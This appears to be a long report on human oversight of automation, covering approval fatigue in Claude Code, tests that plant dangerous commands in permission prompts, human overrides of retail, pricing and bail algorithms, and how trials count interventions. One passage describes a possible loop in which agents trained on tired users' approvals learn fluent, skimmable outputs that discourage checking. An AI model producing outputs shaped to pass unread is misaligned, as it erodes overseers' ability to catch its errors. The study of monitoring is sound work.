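In autumn 2012, Google began letting employees try modified Lexus SUVs that drove themselves on freeways. An employee drove to the freeway and handed over to the car, but had to be ready to take back control at any moment. Camera footage from 2013 showed employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). Google's own account, which Strauss quotes in *Google Reveals Why It Made Its Cars Completely Driverless*, describes an employee who turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat because his phone needed charging.

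A couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to work only on cars that never need a person to take over. John Krafcik, who later headed the project's successor, Waymo, told reporters that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". Strauss also mentions research by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which found that drivers need five to eight seconds to regain control of a partly automated car. At 65 mph, a car covers roughly 145 to 230 metres in that time. Waymo later gave its passengers only two controls, one button to start the ride and another to ask the car to pull over.

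The footage shows that some employees behaved like this, but not how many, and Google published its account while promoting a fully driverless car. It is still a useful warning, because these drivers stopped paying attention even though they were testing unfinished technology and could have died if it failed. The shop manager has less reason to keep watching, since a failure would only waste some lasagne.

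Google's account also claims that people trust technology "very quickly once they see it works". But the insulin users Lawton and colleagues interviewed watched their system closely for weeks before relaxing. How quickly people come to trust a system evidently depends on the system and the person, so a designer should measure this during a supervised period before the trial, for instance by recording how often staff open the order list each week.

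### Permission prompts and dangerous commands

Users who have to approve each of Claude Code's commands eventually stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic has since measured how much these users miss.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

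Testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that tries to block anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and it caught 89% of them. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the check had allowed. The other numbers in this table were calculated by subtraction.

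| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers would have added about half a percentage point to what the check achieved alone.

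Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only some of the misses, since even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands.

These figures may not carry over to real work. The testers were not protecting their own files, so they had little reason to read carefully, and a developer with a real database to lose might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Each session also contained only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points and does not track the same people as they tire. Testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked fastest.

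Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, and used the result to justify making auto mode the default for many customers. The catch rate alone is not enough to judge such a check, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked command, but that figure doesn't separate dangerous commands from harmless ones. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that a designer should consider automatic limits wherever software can recognise the failure.

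Records of real use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is more informative. Plans arrive less often and concern what the user wants, so they may seem more worth reading than the fortieth request to run a command.

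About 62% of users have also at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A designer who plans to use confirmation prompts to keep staff attentive should expect some staff to look for a way to turn the prompts off.

Anthropic also found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that users had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. But users chose the mode themselves. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if manual review were the better safeguard.

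### When it makes sense not to look

A person can miss a failure without being complacent. Neville Moray, who ran the pasteurisation experiment with Lee, argued that even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures, because looking at one thing means not looking at another. In his view, researchers can call someone complacent only after working out how often that person should have looked.

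*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted this for a flight simulation with one automated task. It calculated the most efficient way to divide attention among the tasks, which was the same however reliable the automation was. In earlier experimental data, people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would be expected to make it less efficient. They may have needed time to learn how to divide their attention.

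A simple rule can settle whether a single check is worthwhile:

check if p × L × d > c

Here p is the probability that something has gone wrong, L is the loss if nobody catches it, d is the chance that the person catches it by checking, and c is the cost of the check. The rule assumes that catching the failure avoids the whole loss.

Suppose one command in 1,000 would do $5,000 of damage, and checking a command takes 50 cents' worth of a developer's time. A developer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, like the average tester in Anthropic's study, saves an average of 1/1,000 × $5,000 × 13.6% = $0.68 per check, which is 18 cents more than the check costs. The break-even catch rate is 10%. After 50 or more prompts, testers caught only 5%. At that rate each check saves $0.25 and costs $0.50, so the developer would do better not to check.

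The catch rate and the cost must be for the same way of checking. A glance might cost two cents, catch 5% and save 25 cents, while careful reading might cost 50 cents, catch 60% and save $3. A poor catch rate can therefore be a reason to check more carefully, perhaps on fewer commands, rather than to stop.

People who skip checks may also have the wrong failure rate in mind. After 100 harmless commands in a row, a developer may feel sure that failures are rare. But such a run has a 90% chance of occurring if one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a 61% chance if one in 200 is, so the developer can't tell from it which rate is right. If one in 200 is dangerous, a check with even a 5% chance of catching the danger is worth $1.25, so the developer should keep checking. The rate can also change, for example after a software update or in the week before Christmas, while people keep skipping checks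 out of habit.

People also skip too many checks because the person who does the checking often doesn't bear the loss when an error gets through. The shop manager spends ten minutes on the order list, while head office pays for the waste. If nobody praises her for finding an error or blames her for missing one, she has little reason to read the list at all. Skipping it would be sensible for her, but the chain would get less checking than it needs.

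In a hands-off trial, L should include only the losses that the chain avoids by halting the trial sooner. A manager who spots an order for 900 lasagnes is not allowed to correct it, so her check cannot prevent the waste from that order. It can prevent later losses only if her report leads the chain to halt the trial. Looking once a week for a fault that will keep recurring may therefore be a better use of her time than reading every line of the daily order list.

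### From approving to interrupting

As users of Claude Code gain experience, they seem to move from checking every action to stepping in now and then. In usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, experienced users put the agent on full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, about double the share among new users. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work it does between user messages), compared with about 5% for newer users.

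Anthropic describes this as a shift from reviewing each action to letting the agent run and intervening only when needed. That would be a sensible response to the rule above, since it saves the effort of checking harmless commands. But the rise in interruptions does not show that experienced users watch more closely. Users who have switched off the approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad command there, so they have to interrupt the agent to stop it.

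Anthropic also points out that Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing the setting to suit themselves as they learn the product. The experienced group also excludes everyone who quit early, perhaps because they didn't trust the agent.

The data also cannot show whether the interruptions were warranted, because they record that a user stopped the agent but not what it would have done otherwise. It might have deleted a folder or finished the job correctly. The user might have spotted a mistake, changed her mind or wanted to add a detail. It is equally unclear whether experienced users were right not to interrupt roughly 91% of turns, since some of those turns probably contained errors that nobody noticed. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for software that other companies build on its models,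 it sees only separate actions and cannot link them into a sequence.

The same limits apply to a shop's login records. A manager who opens the order list less often may have learned which days matter, or may have lost interest. The designer has to know which days contained errors, and whether the manager looked on those days, to tell the difference.

### What brings attention back

A visible failure makes people look again, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic test, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two it passed the test but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. The instructions had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

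Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. They caught 12 of the 24 that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Across all tasks, participants were no better at catching silent defects after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, designers can expect very little extra attention from people after a conspicuous mistake.

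This complicates the finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. After one bad lasagne order, the manager may override several orders that week but be no more likely to notice a plausible error in the soup order two weeks later.

People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived. Asking staff how confident they are is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are still watching. Dissanayake and colleagues learned more by asking people how thoroughly they had checked, but only by comparing each person's answers across tasks. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the task where they caught it.

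Time was an even better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the fix itself. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which fits with reading and thinking. A designer who measures attention by counting clicks could therefore rate a careful reader as idle.

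Knowledge of the work also mattered. Beginners in the programming language fixed about 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This favours choosing a watcher for the trial who knows ready meals over one who knows the software.

Before this experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described behaviour much like the checking rule. They checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short or after a run of good results. Some did this knowingly, but others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One noticed when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

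### Design that wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent, the same divided attention that produced complacency in the flight simulator. The agent generates plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, and keeps asking for approval. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill she needs to judge it, a problem Bainbridge warned about in plant operators.

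Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. A tired user tends to approve whatever reads fluently, so training on her approvals could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those would make the next user less likely to look closely. This could happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval counts as success but no longer means that someone has checked. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk, and there is better evidence for its separate links than for the whole loop.

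One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas a person must authorise an agent's actions while they are under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The evidence from coding is mixed. Experienced users of Claude Code do change how they supervise it, but in the programming experiment frequent agent users were no better at finding defects.

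Their remedies fall into six groups. The examples from the shop in this table are illustrations.

| Remedy | What it involves | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | People record their own view before they see the system's | The manager writes down her lasagne figure before she opens the list |
| Decision design | People review only what needs judgement, with related actions together | She reads the week's ten most unusual orders in one sitting |
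| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors and tracks review times | A few false orders appear on her list but never reach the supplier |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without the system | She orders a category outside the trial by hand |
| Workload and scheduling | People take breaks and rotate | Two managers take alternate weeks |
| Role design | Overseers have the right expertise and gain nothing by approving | The person who reads the waste figures has no bonus that depends on the trial |

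Parasuraman and Manzey's findings suggest that training is a weak cure for complacency or automation bias, although regular practice may still preserve the skill a manager needs if the trial halts. The flight simulator results more directly support giving her fewer things to read, at a time when she has no other task, so that seems the better measure to try first. Adding friction may be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and Claude Code's users have readily switched prompts off.

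Planted errors are the most useful remedy for a trial's designer because they measure the catch rate that the checking rule requires. Anthropic's study planted errors by changing the text of a prompt while leaving the real command alone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge performance, and that people may change how they work to score well on it. A manager who knows about the false orders might look for absurd quantities and ignore plausible ones, so the planted errors should resemble the failures the designer fears most.

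The chain would also need many of these errors. If a manager catches 2 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 32%. Even 20 errors over a twelve-week trial would mean nearly two a week in her shop. Pooling results from 30 shops would give a usable average catch rate, but it wouldn't give a reliable rate for any one manager.

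## Checking whether human overrides improve results

A manager who spots an odd order may still make it worse by changing it. Before the supermarket chain bans overrides for twelve weeks, it should check whether managers' changes usually improve the orders. If they do, the ban will waste food and leave shelves empty, and the chain should probably keep its managers involved after the trial. If the changes usually do harm, the ban may pay for itself.

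A shop manager's changes to the software's orders could plausibly improve or worsen results. She knows about the roadworks outside her shop, which aren't in the software's data. But she also changes orders out of habit or because last week's order went wrong, and some of what she knows doesn't affect sales. She can make both helpful and harmful changes in the same week, so the chain needs to know which kind is more common and whether anyone can tell them apart beforehand.

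### Two experiments on car parts

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a retailer of replacement car parts that let its merchants, the staff who manage its products, override its decision software. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the software has little sales history for a new part, so a merchant has more to add.

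A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, the same researchers and Dayton Steele found that merchants who could change the demand forecast used by the stocking algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving the software alone. Strictly, their changes were interventions, not overrides, because the software still made the stocking decision.

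This difference may explain the conflicting results. A merchant who corrects a forecast contributes what she knows about demand and leaves the software to calculate how much stock to order. But neither experiment compared the two kinds of change directly, and the results could also differ because of the products, the merchants or the quality of the software.

The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants and shows where the merchants' changes improved the forecasts. The figures below are mean squared errors adjusted for the number of stores, so lower is better.

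| Products | Software alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| Higher-margin half | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Lower-margin half | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The worse forecasts for lower-margin products could be due to chance. Only 521 products, or 3%, were growing. The 10% of products that had earned the most the year before accounted for about two-thirds of the net profit gain. The top 30% accounted for slightly more than all of it, because the merchants' changes reduced profit on some low-earning products.

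The merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of established products in the higher-margin half and 79% of those in the lower-margin half, so they did not focus on the products where their effort was worthwhile. Each merchant had about 730 products, including those left to the software. Limiting each merchant to the roughly 220 products that earned the most might have kept the whole gain with less work.

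### When information outweighs noise

Kesavan and colleagues also explain how a person with useful knowledge can make forecasts worse. Let e be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus what customers actually wanted, and let a be the manager's change to the forecast. The error after her change is e + a, and its variance is:

variance(e + a) = variance(e) + variance(a) + 2 × covariance(e, a)

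The covariance is negative if she tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Her changes also add variance of their own. If they are right on average, they improve the forecasts only if:

covariance(e, a) < −½ × variance(a)

Suppose the software's lasagne forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 20, and the manager's changes have a standard deviation of 10. If her changes are unrelated to the errors, the error variance rises from 400 to 500. To keep it at 400, her changes must have a correlation of −0.25 with the errors, or −0.5 if the changes are twice as large. A manager who correctly senses that an order is too high can therefore still make the result worse by cutting it too far.

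In the spare-parts experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by tending to offset the software's errors. The net reduction of 1,769 means that the merchants contributed more information than noise. A chain can do the same calculation with its own records if it excludes or corrects the weeks when items were out of stock and sales understated demand.

Inconsistent decisions can reduce profits even when skilled people make them. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices, then showed salespeople their own model's recommendations. According to a later paper on pricing at the online fashion retailer Zalando, these recommendations increased profits. Because each model was based on the salesperson's own pricing, part of the gain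 may have come from applying that person's rules more consistently.

### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

An average can also hide large differences between people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends) and recommended release or detention. The judge then decided. Between October 2016 and March 2020, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

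A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is not a prediction error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct among those defendants with estimated misconduct among the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from differences between judges, who receive cases almost at random.

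On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges did not differ from the others in years of experience, demographics or political affiliation, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A chain therefore can't find its best managers by counting their overrides or picking those who have been there longest.

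The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they use information that the algorithm lacks. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances when deciding whether to set monetary bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to roughly 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such drop.

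The judges may also have had aims other than preventing misconduct, though the law allowed no others. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they changed the definition of misconduct and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages, so other aims are a less likely explanation for the results. Their evidence on why some judges did better is weaker because it relies partly on what judges said about themselves.

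### Habit, overload and outside pressure

Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, gave its managers software that recommended prices for clearance sales. A 2008 pilot raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, but after the wider launch many managers did not follow the recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined seven sales campaigns to find out why. In the winter 2010 campaign, which covered 56 countries, managers of Zara's own stores accepted 61.0% of recommendations and franchise managers accepted 46.4%. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but the managers' median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

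The managers followed an old rule of thumb, cutting a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale or when they wanted to merge two price categories and have fewer prices to set. The software was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to deviate from the software's recommendations for each extra week it would take to sell the stock. Their pay rose with revenue, so a badly designed bonus does not explain these deviations. They seem to have kept watching the stock figures out of habit.

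Workload also mattered, but its effect differed between managers of Zara's own stores and franchise managers. For each extra price they had to set, managers of Zara's own stores were 6.8% more likely to deviate, and their deviations were 22.6% larger. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they had more prices to set. An overloaded manager may therefore return to old habits or accept every recommendation, and a chain can't assume which she will do.

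Zara first added the revenue measure to managers' screens, which had no significant effect. It later added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good. Together, the two changes raised adherence among franchises by 9.5 percentage points.

IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, from the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works, adds that managers who deviated more often earned less revenue. Managers in difficult markets may both deviate more and sell less, so this doesn't prove that deviating reduced revenue.

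Other people's interests can also bias overrides. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe a car-parts retailer whose managers overrode 48% of the software's recommendations about which parts each store should stock. About four in five of these overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistaken. Overrides were more useful for new products and those with volatile demand.

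The same managers made decisions for company-owned and independent stores. The independent owners worried about cash and suspected the software was a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the software about equally often for both groups, but only 7% of their overrides for company stores lowered its recommendation, compared with 37% for independent stores. Those reductions often removed parts that would probably have sold. A chain should check whether its managers' past overrides mostly raised or lowered orders. If managers who pay for waste out of their own budget nearly always cut orders, they may be doing so to protect that budget.

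### Blocking price changes at Zalando

Zalando's software sets prices, and its category managers can lower them further. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two experiments in which the company silently blocked some of these changes. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

For the pilot, they ranked the managers' price changes by the difference between the predicted profit margins at the manager's price and at the software's price. They experimented only on the half that looked worst, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. Over 15 days, blocking these changes raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage is probably this large because the starting profit was small, since one half of the sample was making money and the other half was losing it.

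The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every price change by managers in the treatment group. Where managers had tried to change the price, blocking the change reduced revenue by 38% but had no detectable effect on profit. But blocking only the half of the changes that looked better reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to raise it, although that increase could be due to chance.

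Part of the problem was that a manager chose one discount for every country, while the software priced each country separately. But managers also knew about fashion trends that were not yet in the data. Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should allow promising changes and block the rest, using a prediction that its existing tools can make.

However, the test lasted only two weeks, and a discount that loses money in that time may clear coats that would otherwise need a deeper discount in March. The managers also didn't know about the experiment, so it can't show how they would behave under a ban they knew about.

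### When managers did better than the algorithm

In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report a less favourable result for software from a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Managers assigned legal cases to 39 analysts, and an algorithm assigned them to another 56. The study covered 1,405 cases, which the agency wanted to finish by the end of 2023.

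Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time when managers assigned them. The algorithm lowered this rate by an estimated 5 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between cases and analysts. The estimate is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.07 in the test best suited to so few analysts. Without the adjustments, the gap was 4.3 points and could easily have arisen by chance. Fines, appeals and appeal outcomes did not differ detectably between the groups.

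Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers did better because they matched complex cases to experienced analysts. The managers also knew who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, which the agency's data did not record. However, the algorithm's effect did not vary detectably with case complexity or analyst experience, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The comparison may also have favoured the managers. They had fewer analysts to consider than usual, because the algorithm handled the rest. The algorithm drew up its lists before the agency had hired 34 of the analysts, so it could not have matched cases to them. It also evened out workloads, which may have reduced output.

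Nobody overrode individual assignments in this experiment, so the experiment cannot show whether overrides would have helped. Showing analysts a suggested completion date, a smaller change, seemed to raise timely completion by about 4 points, mainly on cases that managers had assigned.

### Who does better alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on decision tasks than on content-creation tasks.

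This fits the bail study, where the algorithm predicted better than most judges and their overrides did harm. It also suggests that overrides would help more in an office like the one in Peru, if managers there do assign cases better than the algorithm. Before its trial, a chain can roughly compare its managers with the software by asking them to write down their own orders before they see the software's, then checking both against what customers wanted. If the software is clearly better, most overrides will probably make results worse. The average is only a guide, though, because a manager who is less accurate overall can still be right about a particular week, such as the week of the roadworks.

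The results are less negative in forecasting. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. Downward adjustments typically helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse. Forecasters may raise numbers because they hope for good sales.

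Store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* also tended to order more than the software recommended. They put off orders it recommended and rushed to place others it didn't. The abstract gives no figures for the cost. Consistently ordering more looks more like habit than local knowledge, which should sometimes call for more stock and sometimes for less.

But a shop need not welcome every cut, since the supermarket staff Özdemir and Tenhiälä studied often cut orders just after a stockout.

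### Conditions under which overrides help

Four conditions seem to make overrides more useful, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Evidence | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows something that the data lack | Merchants added most on growing products; better judges gave more weight to relevant facts that the algorithm lacked | Partly tested: the experiments varied who could make changes, but not what they knew |
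| The person soon learns how a change turned out | Clearer feedback at Zara increased adherence | Inferred: Zara changed how clear the feedback was, not how quickly it came |
| Each person has few decisions to make | Managers of Zara's own stores deviated more when they had more prices to set | Inferred: nobody tested whether fewer decisions led to better overrides |
| The person gains nothing from pushing results one way | Downward overrides for independent car-parts stores made stocking worse | Observed, but not in a randomised test |

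Private information is the best-supported explanation for why overrides improve results. It also helps explain why overrides can help with some products and hurt with others in the same firm. A designer can look for it by asking staff what information they have that the software lacks, then checking whether past overrides based on that information did better than the rest.

The main argument for quick feedback is that mistakes go uncorrected without it. A judge never learns whether a defendant she detained would have come to court, so nothing corrects her if she is too strict. A shop manager who cuts an order has the same problem, but one who increases an order will see any leftovers within days.

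None of the conditions is enough by itself. Zara's managers earned more when revenue rose, but they still followed a rule that lost revenue. A manager with only ten orders to check may have no information that would improve any of them.

### Ban, ask for a reason or randomise

A hands-off trial bans overrides, so the chain must choose which products to include and how to handle the rest. A ban makes most sense for established products whose past overrides didn't improve results. It is riskier for new products, where merchants' knowledge helped most.

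Banning overrides may also put people off using the system. Normann, Rulié and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment that participants delegated pricing to an algorithm significantly more often when they could override it (*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, 2025). If shops can choose whether to join the trial, a ban could mean that only managers who already like the software take part.

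The chain could instead allow an override only when the manager gives a reason from a short list of facts missing from the data. A manager could then override because a road is closed from Monday, but not because 90 looks too high. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which combined a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, found that many organisations would forecast better if they limited people's adjustments. None of the field experiments above tested a rule that requires reasons, so its benefit is only inferred from the value of managers' private information.

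An example shows what such a rule has to achieve. Suppose managers make 100 overrides a month. Twenty are based on real local facts and save £30 each, while the other 80 cost £10 each.

| Policy | Good overrides allowed | Bad overrides allowed | Monthly result compared with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 20 | 80 | −£200 |
| Ban all | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Require a reason | 15 | 10 | +£350 |

The rule beats a ban here even though it stops five good overrides and lets ten bad ones through. If managers learn to type "roadworks" whenever they dislike an order, the rule will allow every override. The chain should therefore check a sample of the stated facts. It could also ask managers to report only the fact and let a planner outside the shop put it into the forecast, as the spare-parts merchants did with their own knowledge. In either case, the affected products no longer show how the system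 performs alone.

If past records can't show whether overrides help, the chain can choose at random which shops may make them and compare the results. This is the most reliable test, but it needs many shops, because the effect in Peru remained uncertain even with 95 analysts. It also measures the effect of managers as a group better than that of any one manager. A chain with three shops would do better to analyse its past overrides by product and reason, and to keep new products out of the hands-off trial until the software has some sales history for them.

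## Choosing what the trial measures and how to count interventions

A ban on overrides will rarely hold for every order. A manager may persuade head office to pause the software for a day, or a supplier may recall a batch of lasagne, forcing someone to cancel the next delivery. The chain should decide how to count the affected orders before the trial starts, because each method measures something different about the software, and anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the one with the most flattering result.

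### Three results from the same orders

Suppose a grocery chain has staff supervise its ordering software. Staff leave 80% of the software's orders alone, and those earn an average of $11.50 each. They override the other 20%, which then earn an average of $3 each. Those orders would have earned an average of $4 if staff had left them alone, but the chain cannot observe this because the software's original versions never went to the supplier.

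Let q be the share of orders that staff override and U the average earnings of the untouched orders. On the overridden orders, let S be what the system would have earned and P what the orders earned after people changed them. Then:

system-alone result = (1 − q) × U + q × S

supervised result = (1 − q) × U + q × P

untouched-cases result = U

| Result | Calculation | Average per order | Question it answers |
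|---|---|---|---|
| System-alone | 0.8 × $11.50 + 0.2 × $4 | $10.00 | What would the software earn if all its orders stood? |
| Supervised | 0.8 × $11.50 + 0.2 × $3 | $9.80 | What does the chain earn if staff may override? |
| Untouched-cases | $11.50 | $11.50 | What does the software earn on orders that staff accept? |

The overrides cost the chain $0.20 an order, the difference between the first two results. But the chain's accounts contain only the $9.80 and $11.50 figures. A careless analyst could conclude that the software is worth $11.50 an order and that staff are wasting $1.70 of it.

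### Why dropping overridden orders flatters the system

In this example, the untouched-cases result overstates the system-alone result by q × (U − S), or 0.2 × $7.50 = $1.50, even though it includes only the software's own work. Staff tend to step in on difficult orders, such as those for a holiday week or a new product, and the software would have done worse than usual on many of them.

This also distorts comparisons between systems. Suppose a rival program would also average $10.00 an order without intervention, but staff override only 5% of its orders, which would have averaged $4. Its other orders must average $10.32. The first program appears better by $1.18 an order only because staff overrode more of its difficult orders.

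Dropping the cases where people stepped in can also make the software look worse than it was. The store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* departed most from the software's orders when its precision was high, so dropping their overrides would remove some of the cases in which the software did best. An analyst who doesn't know why people stepped in therefore can't correct the result from the untouched cases simply by lowering it.

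### Rescue medication in drug trials

Drug trials face the same problem. If a patient's blood sugar stays too high during a diabetes trial, doctors may give her an extra drug, called rescue medication. Her final blood sugar then reflects both the assigned treatment and the extra drug. Withholding the extra drug could harm her, and dropping her from the analysis would remove a patient for whom the treatment did badly.

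In 2019, ICH, the council through which medicines regulators agree on common standards, adopted guidance on such cases. The European Medicines Agency published it as *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020). Under this guidance, designers define the effect they want to estimate, called the estimand, before choosing a design and an analysis. Rescue medication is an "intercurrent event", meaning something that happens after treatment begins and affects how to interpret the measurements or whether they exist. An intervention in a hands-off trial is the same kind of event.

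Two of the guideline's strategies correspond to the two results that matter most here. Under the "treatment policy" strategy, the analyst uses a patient's final measurement whether or not the patient took rescue medication. Treating overrides the same way gives the supervised result. Under a "hypothetical" strategy, the analyst estimates what the measurement would have been without rescue medication, which corresponds to the system-alone result.

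The choice can change what a trial seems to show. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) discusses PIONEER 1, a trial that compared the diabetes drug semaglutide with a placebo. More patients on the placebo needed rescue medication. If that medication lowered their blood sugar, the gap between the groups would be smaller under the treatment policy strategy than it would have been without rescue. The smaller gap is useful to a doctor who will prescribe extra drugs when patients need them, but a researcher who wants to know what semaglutide does by itself needs an estimate of the gap without rescue.

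The guideline describes five strategies in all. Here is how they apply to the grocery chain.

| Strategy | What the analyst does with an overridden order | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Counts what it earned after the override | $9.80 |
| Hypothetical | Estimates what the system's own order would have earned | $10.00 |
| Composite variable | Counts the override itself as a failure, for example as earnings of $0 | $9.20 |
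| While on treatment | Uses each shop's results only up to its first override | Depends on when staff first step in |
| Principal stratum | Studies only the kind of order that staff would leave alone | $11.50 |

A composite result suits a chain that wants software nobody ever has to correct, because for that chain every override is a failure, whatever the order earned. Stopping at the first override wastes most of the data when overrides are common. If each order has a 20% chance of being overridden, independently of the others, a shop contributes only four orders on average before the first override.

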